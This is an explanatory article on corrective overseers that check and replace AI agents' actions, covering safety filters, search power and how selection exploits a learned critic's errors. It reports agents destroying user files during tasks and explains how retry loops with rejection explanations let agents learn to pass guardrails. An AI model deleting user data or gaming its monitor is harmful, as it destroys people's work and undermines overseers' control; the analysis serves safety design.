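# How Much Search Power a Corrective Overseer Should Be Allowed to Use

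## What a corrective overseer is, and where search enters

A corrective overseer is a safety component that checks the actions an AI agent proposes and replaces those it judges unsafe, whereas a plain monitor can only allow or block them. Engineers first developed such components, called safety filters, for robots, cars and drones. Researchers have since begun to put them around agents built on large language models (LLMs), which run commands, edit files and spend money. Replacing an action is often more useful than blocking it, because a blocked agent may leave the job undone. But the overseer then has to choose the replacement, and it does so using a score that is only an estimate.

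Suppose an administrator asks an LLM agent to free space on a full disk. The agent proposes deleting the largest folder it can find, which holds the backups. The overseer rejects this and draws up thirty alternatives, such as compressing old logs or emptying the package cache. It scores each one for safety and runs the highest-scoring option, which is to delete a directory named "test-env-old". Nobody has opened that directory for months, and nothing in it looks like a backup. But it contains links to live project folders, and the delete command follows links, so it deletes the files in those folders too.

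Accidents like the one on the made-up server have happened. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a testing environment in September 2026. It treated junctions, which are pointers to another location on the disk, as ordinary folders, followed them into the working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covers an agent that was trying to correct an earlier error when it mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, so the correction itself caused the damage. Both accidents involved a task agent, the system that does the user's work. An overseer that searches for housekeeping commands to use as substitutes will run into the same problems, possibly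 more often.

### The parts of a safety filter

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the methods control engineers use, divides every safety filter into a safety monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe. The fallback policy is a safety-first way of behaving, such as braking to a stop. The intervention scheme is the rule that turns a failed check into a different action.

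In the disk example, the monitor is the critic, the model or function that scores how safe an action is. The fallback action, which the designer fixes in advance, is to stop and ask the administrator. The intervention rule is to run the best-scoring alternative if the proposal scores too low, so the overseer has to search for that alternative. It would never search if the designer had chosen a rule that runs the fallback action instead.

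This subject often uses two terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from the results of their actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation; Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the behavior of an agent. A value function predicts long-term usefulness, whereas a reward records only the immediate payoff. Safety also depends on later consequences. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is already unsafe because it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Deleting the only copy of a backup is similar, since it does no harm until another disk fails. A critic for safety is therefore usually an estimate of a value function, which predicts whether trouble lies ahead.

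Control theory can prove that a filter works, and the proof shows where search becomes dangerous. Hsu and colleagues set two requirements. The monitor must pass an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, under any disturbance the model allows. The intervention scheme must block any action that fails this check whenever the fallback itself passes. If both requirements hold and the system starts in a state where the fallback passes, it stays safe no matter what the task policy proposes. The filter might never use the fallback, but it keeps the fallback available.

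Under those conditions, the overseer can safely use any amount of search. Several of the filters in the review search at every step, solving an optimization problem to find the safe action closest to the one the task policy proposed. This is harmless because the monitor's condition covers every possible action, so any action that passes is safe, however unusual.

Such monitors are hard to build. The computation needed to find the exact value function grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables. Nobody can describe a file server with so few. Designers therefore train a neural network to estimate the value, or prompt an LLM to judge, but according to the review, filters with neural network critics come with no guarantees. A learned critic is right about most of the actions it was trained or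 checked on, but the proof requires it to be right about every action.

A fallback can itself cause harm or involve search. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the three-part filter to LLM agents and point out that an agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer a car towards safety. Their fallback is an action that a learned critic scores highly, so it already involves search, unlike a fallback in the narrower sense of an action fixed beforehand.

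### Checking an action and searching for one

The reference distribution is the source from which an overseer draws its candidates before any selection, for example the commands an LLM would ordinarily write when asked to free disk space. An out-of-distribution action is one unlike those on which the critic was trained or checked. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behavior and cannot try new actions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines out-of-distribution actions as those outside the range of the policy that produced the record, and notes that value estimates for them are often inaccurate.

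Familiarity depends on the situation as well as the action. Deleting an old test directory is very common, but the critic has rarely or never encountered a test directory full of links to live data.

A critic can misjudge both the actions that the task agent proposes and those that the overseer finds by searching. The task agent's reasons for proposing an action usually have little to do with where the critic is weak. The overseer, however, picks an action because of its score, so an undeserved high score is itself a cause of the pick.

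Suppose a critic wrongly passes one action in a thousand. If it checks a single proposal, it will almost certainly be right. But if the overseer uses it to score a thousand independent alternatives, the critic will more likely than not make at least one such mistake, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. If a wrongly passed action also gets an inflated score, the overseer will run it.

Published error rates nearly always concern checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier stands in for the user who would otherwise approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research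 vendor inserted one dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. That is a strong result for a checker, but an agent or an experimenter proposed every action in these tests. No process searched the alternatives for the one the classifier was most likely to approve, so the figures don't show how well the classifier would do against such a search.

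*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows how much the actions a critic scores highest can differ from the actions it was trained on. The paper trained critics on recorded actions in simulated control tasks, then searched for the action each critic scored highest. It measured the force of each action as a share of the maximum possible. The recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the task, while the top-scoring actions averaged between 0.94 and 0.99. Search found actions near the limit of what the simulated bodies could do, where the critics had little or no data.

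A: *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of pushing actions towards higher critic scores. One of them raised scores more than best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It also produced the actions farthest from the recorded data. Such extreme actions could in principle be good, but these did not perform well. Their scores had gone up because the search had found the critic's errors.

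Accuracy still helps someone building a searching overseer choose between critics, though it is a poor guide to how much search the chosen critic can support. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models (critics that score LLM answers), found that accuracy on its questions was a strong signal of how well a reward model would do in best-of-N selection.

Selecting the best of several answers is also harder than comparing two. In *RMGAP* (2026), a leading reward model picked the better of two answers 70% of the time, while the strongest model found the best of four only about 49% of the time. Guessing would score 50% and 25%, respectively, so much of the drop reflects the harder task, and the result is weaker evidence for exploitable errors than the control experiments.

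An overseer's accuracy can be misleading even when it does no search. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict when an LLM agent's run would fail. Given one failing and one successful example, the critic ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. When it was allowed to interrupt runs, one agent's success rate fell by 26 percentage points, while another's barely changed. The interruptions did harm by derailing runs that would have succeeded. Accurately scoring proposed actions therefore does not establish that intervening is safe, even before considering what the overseer replaces those actions with.

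Under search, the kind of error matters more. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes and checks olympiad proofs. A false accept ends the search on an invalid proof, while a false reject only delays the search, so the system accepts a proof only when all sixteen judgments, eight from each of two models, are favorable. In an audit of 300 proofs, one model alone wrongly accepted 4.5% of the incorrect ones, and requiring the second model's agreement reduced this to 1.1%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly reports that, in training, accuracy measures that weigh errors by their harm predicted results better than plain accuracy did.

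False rejects matter for a further reason in an overseer. If the critic rejects the task agent's original proposal when it was safe, it starts an unnecessary search that may replace the proposal with something worse.

### Search power

Search power is how strongly the overseer selects by the critic's score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the term optimization pressure for much the same thing, and reports a finding from earlier work that the gap between score and true quality widens as pressure grows. The gap comes from the evaluator, whatever the searcher intends, so even an overseer that aims only for safety will find its critic's mistakes if it searches hard enough.

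The simplest measure of search power is the number of candidates. Thirty alternatives on the disk mean more search power than three if they really differ, but thirty spellings of the same command add almost nothing.

Retries are also a form of search, although they look less like it. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail blocks an action and returns a short explanation, and the task agent proposes a revised action from the same state. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent may refuse or revise, and the guardrail checks any revision again. At any single step, each of these guardrails is a plain monitor, but over several steps the loop keeps producing actions until one passes, so the guardrail's verdicts select the action. The explanation makes this selection stronger because the agent learns what to change to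 pass. Anthropic's auto mode works this way too, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. Its retry budget is three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and its fallback is to hand control to a person.

Search depth is the number of steps the overseer looks ahead. Some depth is necessary. In the drone example, an overseer that examined only the next instant would find nothing wrong. But each added step multiplies the number of action sequences the overseer can compare, and may require the critic to evaluate situations less like those it was trained on.

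The numbers of candidates and retries and the depth of search all measure effort. The last measure, distance from the reference distribution, measures the outcome, which is how much the selected actions differ from those the source would have produced without selection. It catches cases that a count misses, like the optimizer that went further from the data than best-of-N did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains the tradeoff in limiting this distance. A system held close to a mediocre reference policy can do little better than that policy, while a loosely constrained system can exploit the errors in its score.

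Too little search power and too much are therefore both risky. An overseer that considers only three alternatives for the full disk may find that all three delete something valuable, when a fourth would have moved the old logs to another drive. More candidates help only if the reference distribution has good coverage, meaning that it includes the good actions one hopes to find. If the overseer considers three thousand alternatives, these will probably include both the safe move and the linked directory.

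*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of systems that draw answers, discard those a verifier rejects, and submit one of the rest at random. An imperfect verifier does about as well as a perfect one when there are few draws, but false accepts limit the success rate as draws increase. Submitting the top-scoring candidate instead can be worse than that. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for the selection methods it studies, the true result either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses once, at a point the paper calls the hacking threshold. Where the threshold exists, stronger selection improves the true result up to that point. Beyond it, the true result gets worse while the score continues to rise, which is called overoptimization. An overseer that watches only the score cannot tell when it has crossed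 the threshold.

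## Block, fall back, edit or search: choosing what the overseer may do

An overseer's search power depends first on what its designer lets it do after an action fails the check. In order of increasing freedom, it can block the action, switch to a fallback action fixed in advance, make the smallest change that passes the check, hand control to a policy trained to recover, or search all available actions for the highest-scoring one. Each added freedom gives the critic more influence over which action runs, so more of its scores have to be right.

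### Blocking and falling back

A blocking overseer scores the proposal and, if the score is too low, cancels it without running anything in its place. The critic makes a single yes-or-no decision. The overseer is safe if the critic catches every unsafe proposal and doing nothing is safe at that moment. Doing nothing is usually safe for the server with the full disk, which can wait another ten minutes while someone looks at it, but not for a car on a motorway.

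An overseer with a fixed fallback replaces a rejected action with a default one, such as braking. The critic still makes only one yes-or-no decision, because there is only one possible replacement, but the fallback has to work from whatever state the system is in. Braking fails, for example, if a drone is already flying too fast to avoid an obstacle.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes an overseer that tests its fallback policy before allowing a proposed action. The overseer simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by the fallback. If the fallback reaches a state where the system can rest safely, within a set number of steps and without passing through an unsafe state, the overseer allows the action. Otherwise it runs the fallback immediately, which will work because the overseer confirmed this one step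 earlier. Bastani proves that the system stays safe forever if it starts at a safe resting point and the simulation is exact. The overseer can also count a simulation that runs out of time as a failed check, since it already has a fallback that works.

The fallback policy does not need to be proven safe because the simulation tests where it leads each time, so Bastani suggests training part of it by reinforcement learning. A weak fallback reduces performance, not safety. If it can only hold a robot still, the overseer will approve only actions that leave the robot at rest, and the robot will never move.

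*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares model predictive shielding with two related methods, one of which is gatekeeper. Shielding checks only whether the fallback would work after one more step of the agent's plan, so it rejects a plan if the fallback would fail after one step but work after thirty. Gatekeeper simulates switching to the fallback at every step up to a horizon and keeps the latest switch that passes. Shielding is the special case of gatekeeper with a single switching time. The paper proves that gatekeeper leaves the agent alone wherever shielding would.

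The other method, the backup control barrier function, never runs the fallback. It calculates the smallest safety margin the system would have if the fallback took over now, and limits how fast that margin can shrink, with a tighter limit as the margin nears zero. Among the actions that stay within the limit, it picks the one closest to the proposal.

In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a pocket in the wall. Shielding and the barrier function kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, left after the obstacle had passed, and reached the goal. Gatekeeper let the agent's own controller run for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% for shielding and 28.8% for the barrier function. In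 a highway simulation, all three methods reached the goal, but shielding and the barrier function forced a lane change even though the car's lane was clear.

Gatekeeper gets these results by searching, but only over when to switch to a known fallback. In the corridor, it chose from a hundred switching times. This search is harmless if the simulation is exact, but otherwise the late switches carry the most risk because they rely on the predictions furthest ahead. Kim and colleagues list model accuracy and fallback quality as limits that all three methods share.

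### Making the smallest change

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a "safety layer" that keeps a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data center, within a limit by changing the proposed action as little as possible. The critic is a small neural network that predicts how strongly an action will move the quantity. Let c be the quantity's current value, C its upper limit, p the proposed action and g the predicted effect of each unit of action. The predicted next value is c + g·p. The layer then computes the action a that will run:

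λ = max(0, (g·p + c − C) / (g·g))

a = p − λg

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. If that is zero or less, λ is zero and the proposal runs unchanged. Otherwise the formula changes the action just enough for the predicted value to equal C. When there are several limits, the layer computes λ for each and corrects only for the limit with the largest λ. This gives the smallest change as long as no more than one limit constrains the action at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is the closest.

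In one of their test tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball on a line from 0 to 1. Leaving the line is a violation, so they set the layer's limits at 0.1 and 0.9 to leave a margin. Suppose the ball is at 0.85 and the network predicts that each unit of velocity will move it 0.1 before the next decision. The agent proposes a velocity of 0.8, which would take the ball to 0.93. Then λ = (0.08 + 0.85 − 0.9) / 0.01 = 3, and the new velocity is 0.8 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. The ball should now reach exactly 0.9. If the agent had proposed 0.3, the ball would have reached only 0.88, and the layer would not have changed the velocity.

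The network always predicts that a corrected action will put the ball exactly on the limit, so if it underestimates the action's effect at all, the ball goes past the limit. In this example, the slack absorbs the error until the true effect is three times the predicted one and the ball reaches 1.0.

Measured by the number of candidates, the safety layer has enormous search power, since it considers every possible velocity. But it ranks them by closeness to the proposal and uses the critic only to set the limit, so an inflated safety score doesn't move an action up the ranking. The linear formula also limits the critic's errors. The actions it approves always form one unbroken region, so it can misplace the region's edge but cannot approve an isolated bad action surrounded by rejected ones. Dalal and colleagues first tried a general neural network without this restriction. It corrected unsafe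 actions, but each correction needed a slow numerical search that was sometimes unstable and could settle on a worse answer.

With the safety layer, the agent never violated a limit in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. Without it, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. The critic learned from episodes of random actions. When Dalal and colleagues repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the critic's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer performed worse. They attribute this to less exploration in the data. A critic that has to correct actions needs training on a wide range of them, even if that makes its predictions less accurate on average.

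The method suits systems in which an action's effect shows up within a few steps and grows roughly in proportion to the action's size. An LLM agent's commands meet neither condition. Deleting the only backup may do no harm for months. It is also hard to define how close two commands are, since one stray space can turn a command that deletes a folder into one that deletes the whole disk.

### Learned recovery and learned editing

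*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed fallback with a learned one. A critic estimates the probability that the system will violate a constraint, giving less weight to later violations. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over until the task agent's proposals pass again. The critic first learns from recorded examples of violations, which people can collect under supervision, and it keeps learning while the system runs.

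Thananjeyan and colleagues train the recovery policy to minimize the critic's risk estimate, so the search happens during training. The policy learns to produce the actions that the critic rates safest, including any whose risk it underestimates. Counting candidate actions at the moment of intervention would miss this search, because the policy supplies only one action at a time.

Thananjeyan and colleagues state that the method protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk. In practice, it reduces violations but does not eliminate them. Across six simulated tasks, it traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and about three times more efficiently on a physical robot.

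A recovery policy ignores the task while it is in control. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, train an editor that takes the task into account. In their system, SEditor, one policy proposes an action p and the editor adds an adjustment to produce the final action a. The editor learns to raise a safety score while paying this penalty:

max(0, Q(p) − Q(a))

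Q, a second critic, estimates how useful an action is for the task. The penalty is the task value that the edit loses, or zero if the edited action is at least as useful as the original. Training also raises the weight on safety when violations exceed a target and lowers it when they fall below it.

The editor can make changes of any size, up to replacing the whole proposal. But most edits are small, because the editor starts from the proposal and most proposals are already safe. When Yu and colleagues made the editor write the whole action from scratch, task performance fell in their robot navigation tests.

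They also replaced the penalty on lost task value with one on the size of the change, which is what the safety layer minimizes. This made little difference in the navigation tests, but in a car race with obstacles the agent made almost no progress. Two nearly identical steering commands can have very different consequences. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another learned filter that keeps the size penalty, on the grounds that smaller corrections leave the agent more options.

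A size penalty does have an advantage for an overseer that relies on learned scores, though, because the size of a change doesn't have to be estimated. SEditor's penalty depends on a critic. If that critic overrates an edited action, the penalty disappears and nothing keeps the editor near the proposal. Such an editor can exploit errors in two critics.

SEditor met its target of at most one violation per 2,000 steps on most of the 14 tasks. On some, it violated constraints up to 200 times less often than an agent that was trained without constraints and did the task about as well. But it learns which actions are unsafe by taking them, so it needs a simulator or another setting where violations do no damage. Yu and colleagues also report that its violation rate sometimes fluctuated around the target. One violation in 2,000 steps is good for a simulated robot but would be unacceptable on a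 server where each violation could destroy data.

### Searching for the highest score

The filter in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) has the most freedom. It runs the task agent's proposed action if the critic scores it above a threshold, and otherwise runs whichever action scores highest. The critic learns to give higher scores the further the system is from danger, so the replacement action tends to move the system well inside the safe region, whereas the safety layer stops right at the edge of that region.

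Sue and colleagues prove that this works if the critic's scores exactly equal the true values, and acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold otherwise. To compensate for an imperfect critic, they raise the threshold so that the filter intervenes earlier. In their tests, this kept the systems safe despite the critic's errors.

Raising the threshold guards against wrongly approved proposals, but it doesn't limit the replacement, which is still the action with the highest score. It also makes the filter search more often, because more proposals fail the check. This worked on two simple simulated vehicles and a soft robotic limb, which have simple controls. An LLM agent can write an enormous variety of commands, so the search has far more chances to find an action that is mistakenly scored too high.

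### What correction costs the task

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect safety filter need not make an agent worse at its job, although engineers have often assumed that any safety filter must. They call an action safe if, whatever happens next, the agent can still avoid failure forever. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe. If an agent trains and later runs with the same perfect filter, the best performance it can reach equals that of the best policy that never fails.

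The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, and the filter allows them all, so that policy remains available. No filtered policy can beat it, because every action the filter lets through is also safe.

The result does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to propose the best safe action itself, so in the long run the overseer does not need to search for a good replacement and can use a crude safe default. But Oh and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents that never learned from the filter repeated their unsafe proposals and swung back and forth as the filter overrode them. An LLM agent whose model stays fixed could do the same, and the choice of replacement would then affect how well the agent works.

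The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the agent trains with it. A learned filter is imperfect: it can pass an unsafe action, which can cause the agent to fail, or reject a safe action that the best safe policy may need. The proof also requires the filter to stay fixed, so it does not cover a critic that keeps learning during use, as Recovery RL's does.

Oh and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on a simulated car. One used a learned estimate of safety, while the other simulated the proposal followed by the learned fallback policy and passed the proposal only if the car came to a stop safely. The simulation filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The learned-estimate filter had some, though fewer than two standard methods without a filter. Agents trained with either filter did the tasks at least as well as those trained without one. Both filters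 used a learned fallback policy, so the difference in violations came from having an exact way to check it.

Even a perfect filter can make learning harder. In the ball example, the layer reduces a proposed velocity of 0.8 to 0.5, and it would do the same to a velocity of 2 or 20. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Because many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action, they also lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from its results which proposal was closest to being safe.

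Many learning algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of a value estimate. Action aliasing makes that estimate flat across the affected unsafe actions, so the policy gets no signal to move towards safe ones. In a simulated quadrotor example from Markgraf and colleagues, the policy still proposed unsafe actions after 50 updates, and the corrected actions were not the best safe ones.

A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The agent can then learn that 0.8 is better than 20. The penalty also changes the goal, since the agent gives up some reward to avoid triggering the filter.

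Markgraf and colleagues also studied filters built into the policy itself, where the algorithm calculates how changing the proposal would change the corrected action. The calculated effect is zero when a change only moves the proposal further into or out of the unsafe region. In their experiments, action aliasing did more damage with built-in filters than with filters that were part of the environment, but with a suitable penalty the built-in filters performed as well or better.

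This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the best policy an agent could reach and assumes that its learning algorithm finds it. Aliasing can prevent the algorithm from finding that policy.

A fixed fallback causes the most extreme aliasing, because it turns every unsafe proposal into the same action. In Recovery RL, a task policy that learned only from the actions that ran would never connect its unsafe proposals with what followed, so Thananjeyan and colleagues record each outcome as if the original proposal had caused it. The policy then learns what its proposals lead to with the filter present, but different unsafe proposals can still have the same outcome. A designer who replaces an LLM agent's commands should at least record the substitution where the agent can read it, or the agent will mistake the output for the result of its own command.

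### When blocking is enough

There is a good case for letting an overseer only block actions. It cannot introduce a new harmful action because it never introduces any. Its mistakes are also easier to notice. If it blocks something harmless, the job stops and someone complains, whereas a bad replacement action can go unnoticed until the damage appears.

Retries are also a form of search, however, so a designer who wants to avoid search needs a small retry budget as well.

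The main objection to blocking is that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is in a moving car. In software, an overseer that halts an agent halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in each place.

Bastani's method suggests a partial answer. Blocking is a fallback whose action is to do nothing, so the overseer can check before each step whether stopping right after it would be safe. It would then not let the agent start moving the database until the agent has arranged to keep the original intact. This makes blocking safe in many more situations, though not in a car, where stopping safely takes several actions.

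Blocking can also prevent a legitimate task from being completed. The robot in the corridor stayed safe in its pocket but never arrived. Dalal and colleagues describe a similar drawback in industry, where a cautious backup controller takes over from the main one near a limit and runs the plant less efficiently until the danger has passed. They propose small corrections to make such takeovers rarer. That is a good reason to allow editing when the critic has proved reliable on the edited actions. The critic's accuracy on the task agent's original proposals is weaker evidence of that reliability, for the reasons that apply to any search.

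On the server with the full disk, deleting a directory may be irreversible and asking the administrator is a safe default. The overseer should therefore have asked instead of using a learned critic to search thirty alternatives. Moving old logs to another drive is easy to undo, so a tested overseer could reasonably make that substitution without asking.

| Can someone undo the harm? | Is there a safe default? | How good is the critic? | What the overseer may do |
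|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Exact for every action it might consider | Any intervention, including open search |
| No | Yes | Learned | Block or use the fixed fallback |
| Yes | Yes | Learned, with no tests on replacement actions | Block or use the fixed fallback |
| Yes | Yes | Learned, and reliable in tests on replacement actions | Make the smallest change that passes with some slack; otherwise use the fallback |
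| Yes | No | Learned, with no tests on replacement actions | Let the proposal run, alert a person and prepare to undo it |
| Yes | No | Learned, and reliable in tests on replacement actions | Make a small edit, use a learned recovery policy or search a few familiar actions |
| No | No | Learned | Keep the agent out of such situations by checking in advance that a default will remain available; if it is already in one, use a recovery procedure that people have tested beforehand |

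## How searching finds the critic's mistakes

When an overseer picks the action with the highest score, that score is usually too high, but this does not always mean that the search did harm. Whether more search finds better or worse actions depends on which actions the critic gets wrong and how large its worst errors are, and neither can be worked out from its average error rate.

### The winner's curse

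Write the score of a candidate action as

S = V + E

where V is the action's true value and E is the critic's error. Suppose the errors average zero, so the critic is not optimistic overall. The winning score will still be inflated, because a candidate can come top by being good or by getting a lucky error, and the winner usually has some of both. This effect is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

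If the true value V and the critic's error E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Because V and E have equal variance, half of any score is true value on average and half is error. The chosen action therefore has an average true value of about 1.1. With 100 candidates, the top score averages about 3.5 and the true value about 1.8.

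The critic's overestimate grew from 1.1 to 1.8, but the true value also rose, so searching still helped. A designer who saw only the growing overestimate might cut the number of candidates and end up with worse replacements.

The gap does matter if the overseer compares scores with a fixed safety limit. Suppose an action is safe only if its true value is at least 2. A candidate that scores 3.5 seems to pass easily, but its expected value is 1.75 and it has only about a 36% chance of being safe. Halving every score before the comparison corrects this without changing which candidate wins.

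Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the calculation to errors that depend on the true value. If a is the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance, the true value makes up this share of a very high score:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the share is one half, as above. If true values vary more than errors, the share is always positive, so selecting harder keeps yielding better actions. Among the very top candidates, though, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero, so the score hardly helps tell better candidates from worse ones.

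The share can be negative if errors vary more than true values and the critic strongly overrates bad actions. But in this model such a critic would also rank ordinary actions backwards, so any routine accuracy test would expose it. A critic that ranks ordinary actions well and errs only on the actions it scores highest is more dangerous.

### Rare large errors

A second critic might score 999 actions in a thousand exactly right and give the remaining one 10 extra points, whatever its quality. The variance of its errors would be about 0.1, a tenth of the first critic's, so it would do better on most accuracy tests. The table compares the two critics, with true values distributed as before.

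| Candidates | Normal errors: top score | Normal errors: true value | Rare large errors: top score | Rare large errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

The second critic is better with 10 or 100 candidates. With 1,000, the pool will probably contain at least one of the overrated actions, which will be picked because it scores higher than every accurately scored action, so the true value of the pick falls.

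Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values and a system accepts only candidates scoring above some threshold. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold makes the average true value of accepted candidates grow without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, that average returns to what it would be with no selection.

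When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an extremely high score probably comes from a good action with a moderately lucky error. When errors are heavy-tailed, such a score most likely comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about the action. The overseer then does no better than picking at random from the commands the LLM ordinarily writes, though it also does no worse if the errors are independent of the true values.

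Kwa and colleagues also show that staying close to the reference distribution doesn't protect against heavy tails. A policy can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the policy stays very close to the reference and its true value doesn't improve. Best-of-N is less exposed because it can find only the outliers among its N draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of moderately heavy-tailed scores.

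Safety scores usually have a best possible outcome. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what best-of-N does when true values have an upper limit. With independent normal errors, the true value of the chosen action approaches that limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off above the average. With still heavier tails, such as those of the Student t distribution, it eventually falls back to the average.

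### Errors that are largest on bad actions

Search can do worse than a random pick when the size of the critic's errors depends on the action's quality. Suppose good and bad actions are equally common, with true values of 2 and 0. The critic's errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on good actions and 2 on bad ones. Among candidates that score above 2, good actions outnumber bad ones about three to one. Among those that score above 6, bad actions outnumber good ones about forty to one. A light search therefore finds mostly good actions, but a search hard enough to reach scores above 6 finds almost only bad ones.

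Gui and colleagues prove that with normally distributed errors like these, selection ends at the true value where the errors are widest. In their simulations, best-of-N did worse than random choice in the worst case, and in one of the failing cases the critic still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

An overseer's critic may well have errors of this kind, because it is least reliable on out-of-distribution actions, which include the most destructive ones.

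Evidence from real reward models points more to this kind of dependence than to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 LLM outputs with one reward model, and the scores looked close to normally distributed. Overoptimization shouldn't occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, yet earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had found it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true values.

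Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six were on the same task, writing short Python programs, so nearly half the reward models failed at it. For three of them, taking the better-scoring of two programs was worse than taking one at random. An overseer for an LLM agent spends much of its time judging code and commands, so this is the most relevant of the five tasks.

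### Which Goodhart failures an overseer faces

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A common classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divides such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

Regressional failure is the winner's curse. It affects every overseer that selects by an imperfect score, but it is the mildest of the four types of failure. Extremal failure happens when the overseer selects actions outside the range where the score tracked the true value, as with the critic whose errors were widest on bad actions. It is the main risk for an overseer with a learned critic and many actions to choose from, and tests with few candidates can miss it.

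Causal failure happens when the critic's score relies on something that correlates with safety but doesn't cause it. Suppose careful engineers explain their delete commands in comments, and a critic trained on their records learns that commented commands rarely do damage. An overseer that searches for high scores will favor deletions with reassuring comments, even though the comments don't make them safer. Any critic trained only on records of agents working, and never on the results of replacing their actions, can fail this way.

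Adversarial failure requires something that works to defeat the score, so it is a minor concern if the overseer picks from a short list of commands that a person wrote. It becomes serious if the task agent writes the alternatives and receives an explanation of each rejection, or if text from an untrusted web page can influence what the agent proposes.

### How a critic can learn from its own overestimates

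So far we have treated the critic as fixed, so its errors do damage only when the overseer selects an action. Many critics also select actions during training, which can introduce errors even into the scores of familiar actions.

Q-learning, a standard way to train a value function, estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings and the best action available afterwards:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next situation)

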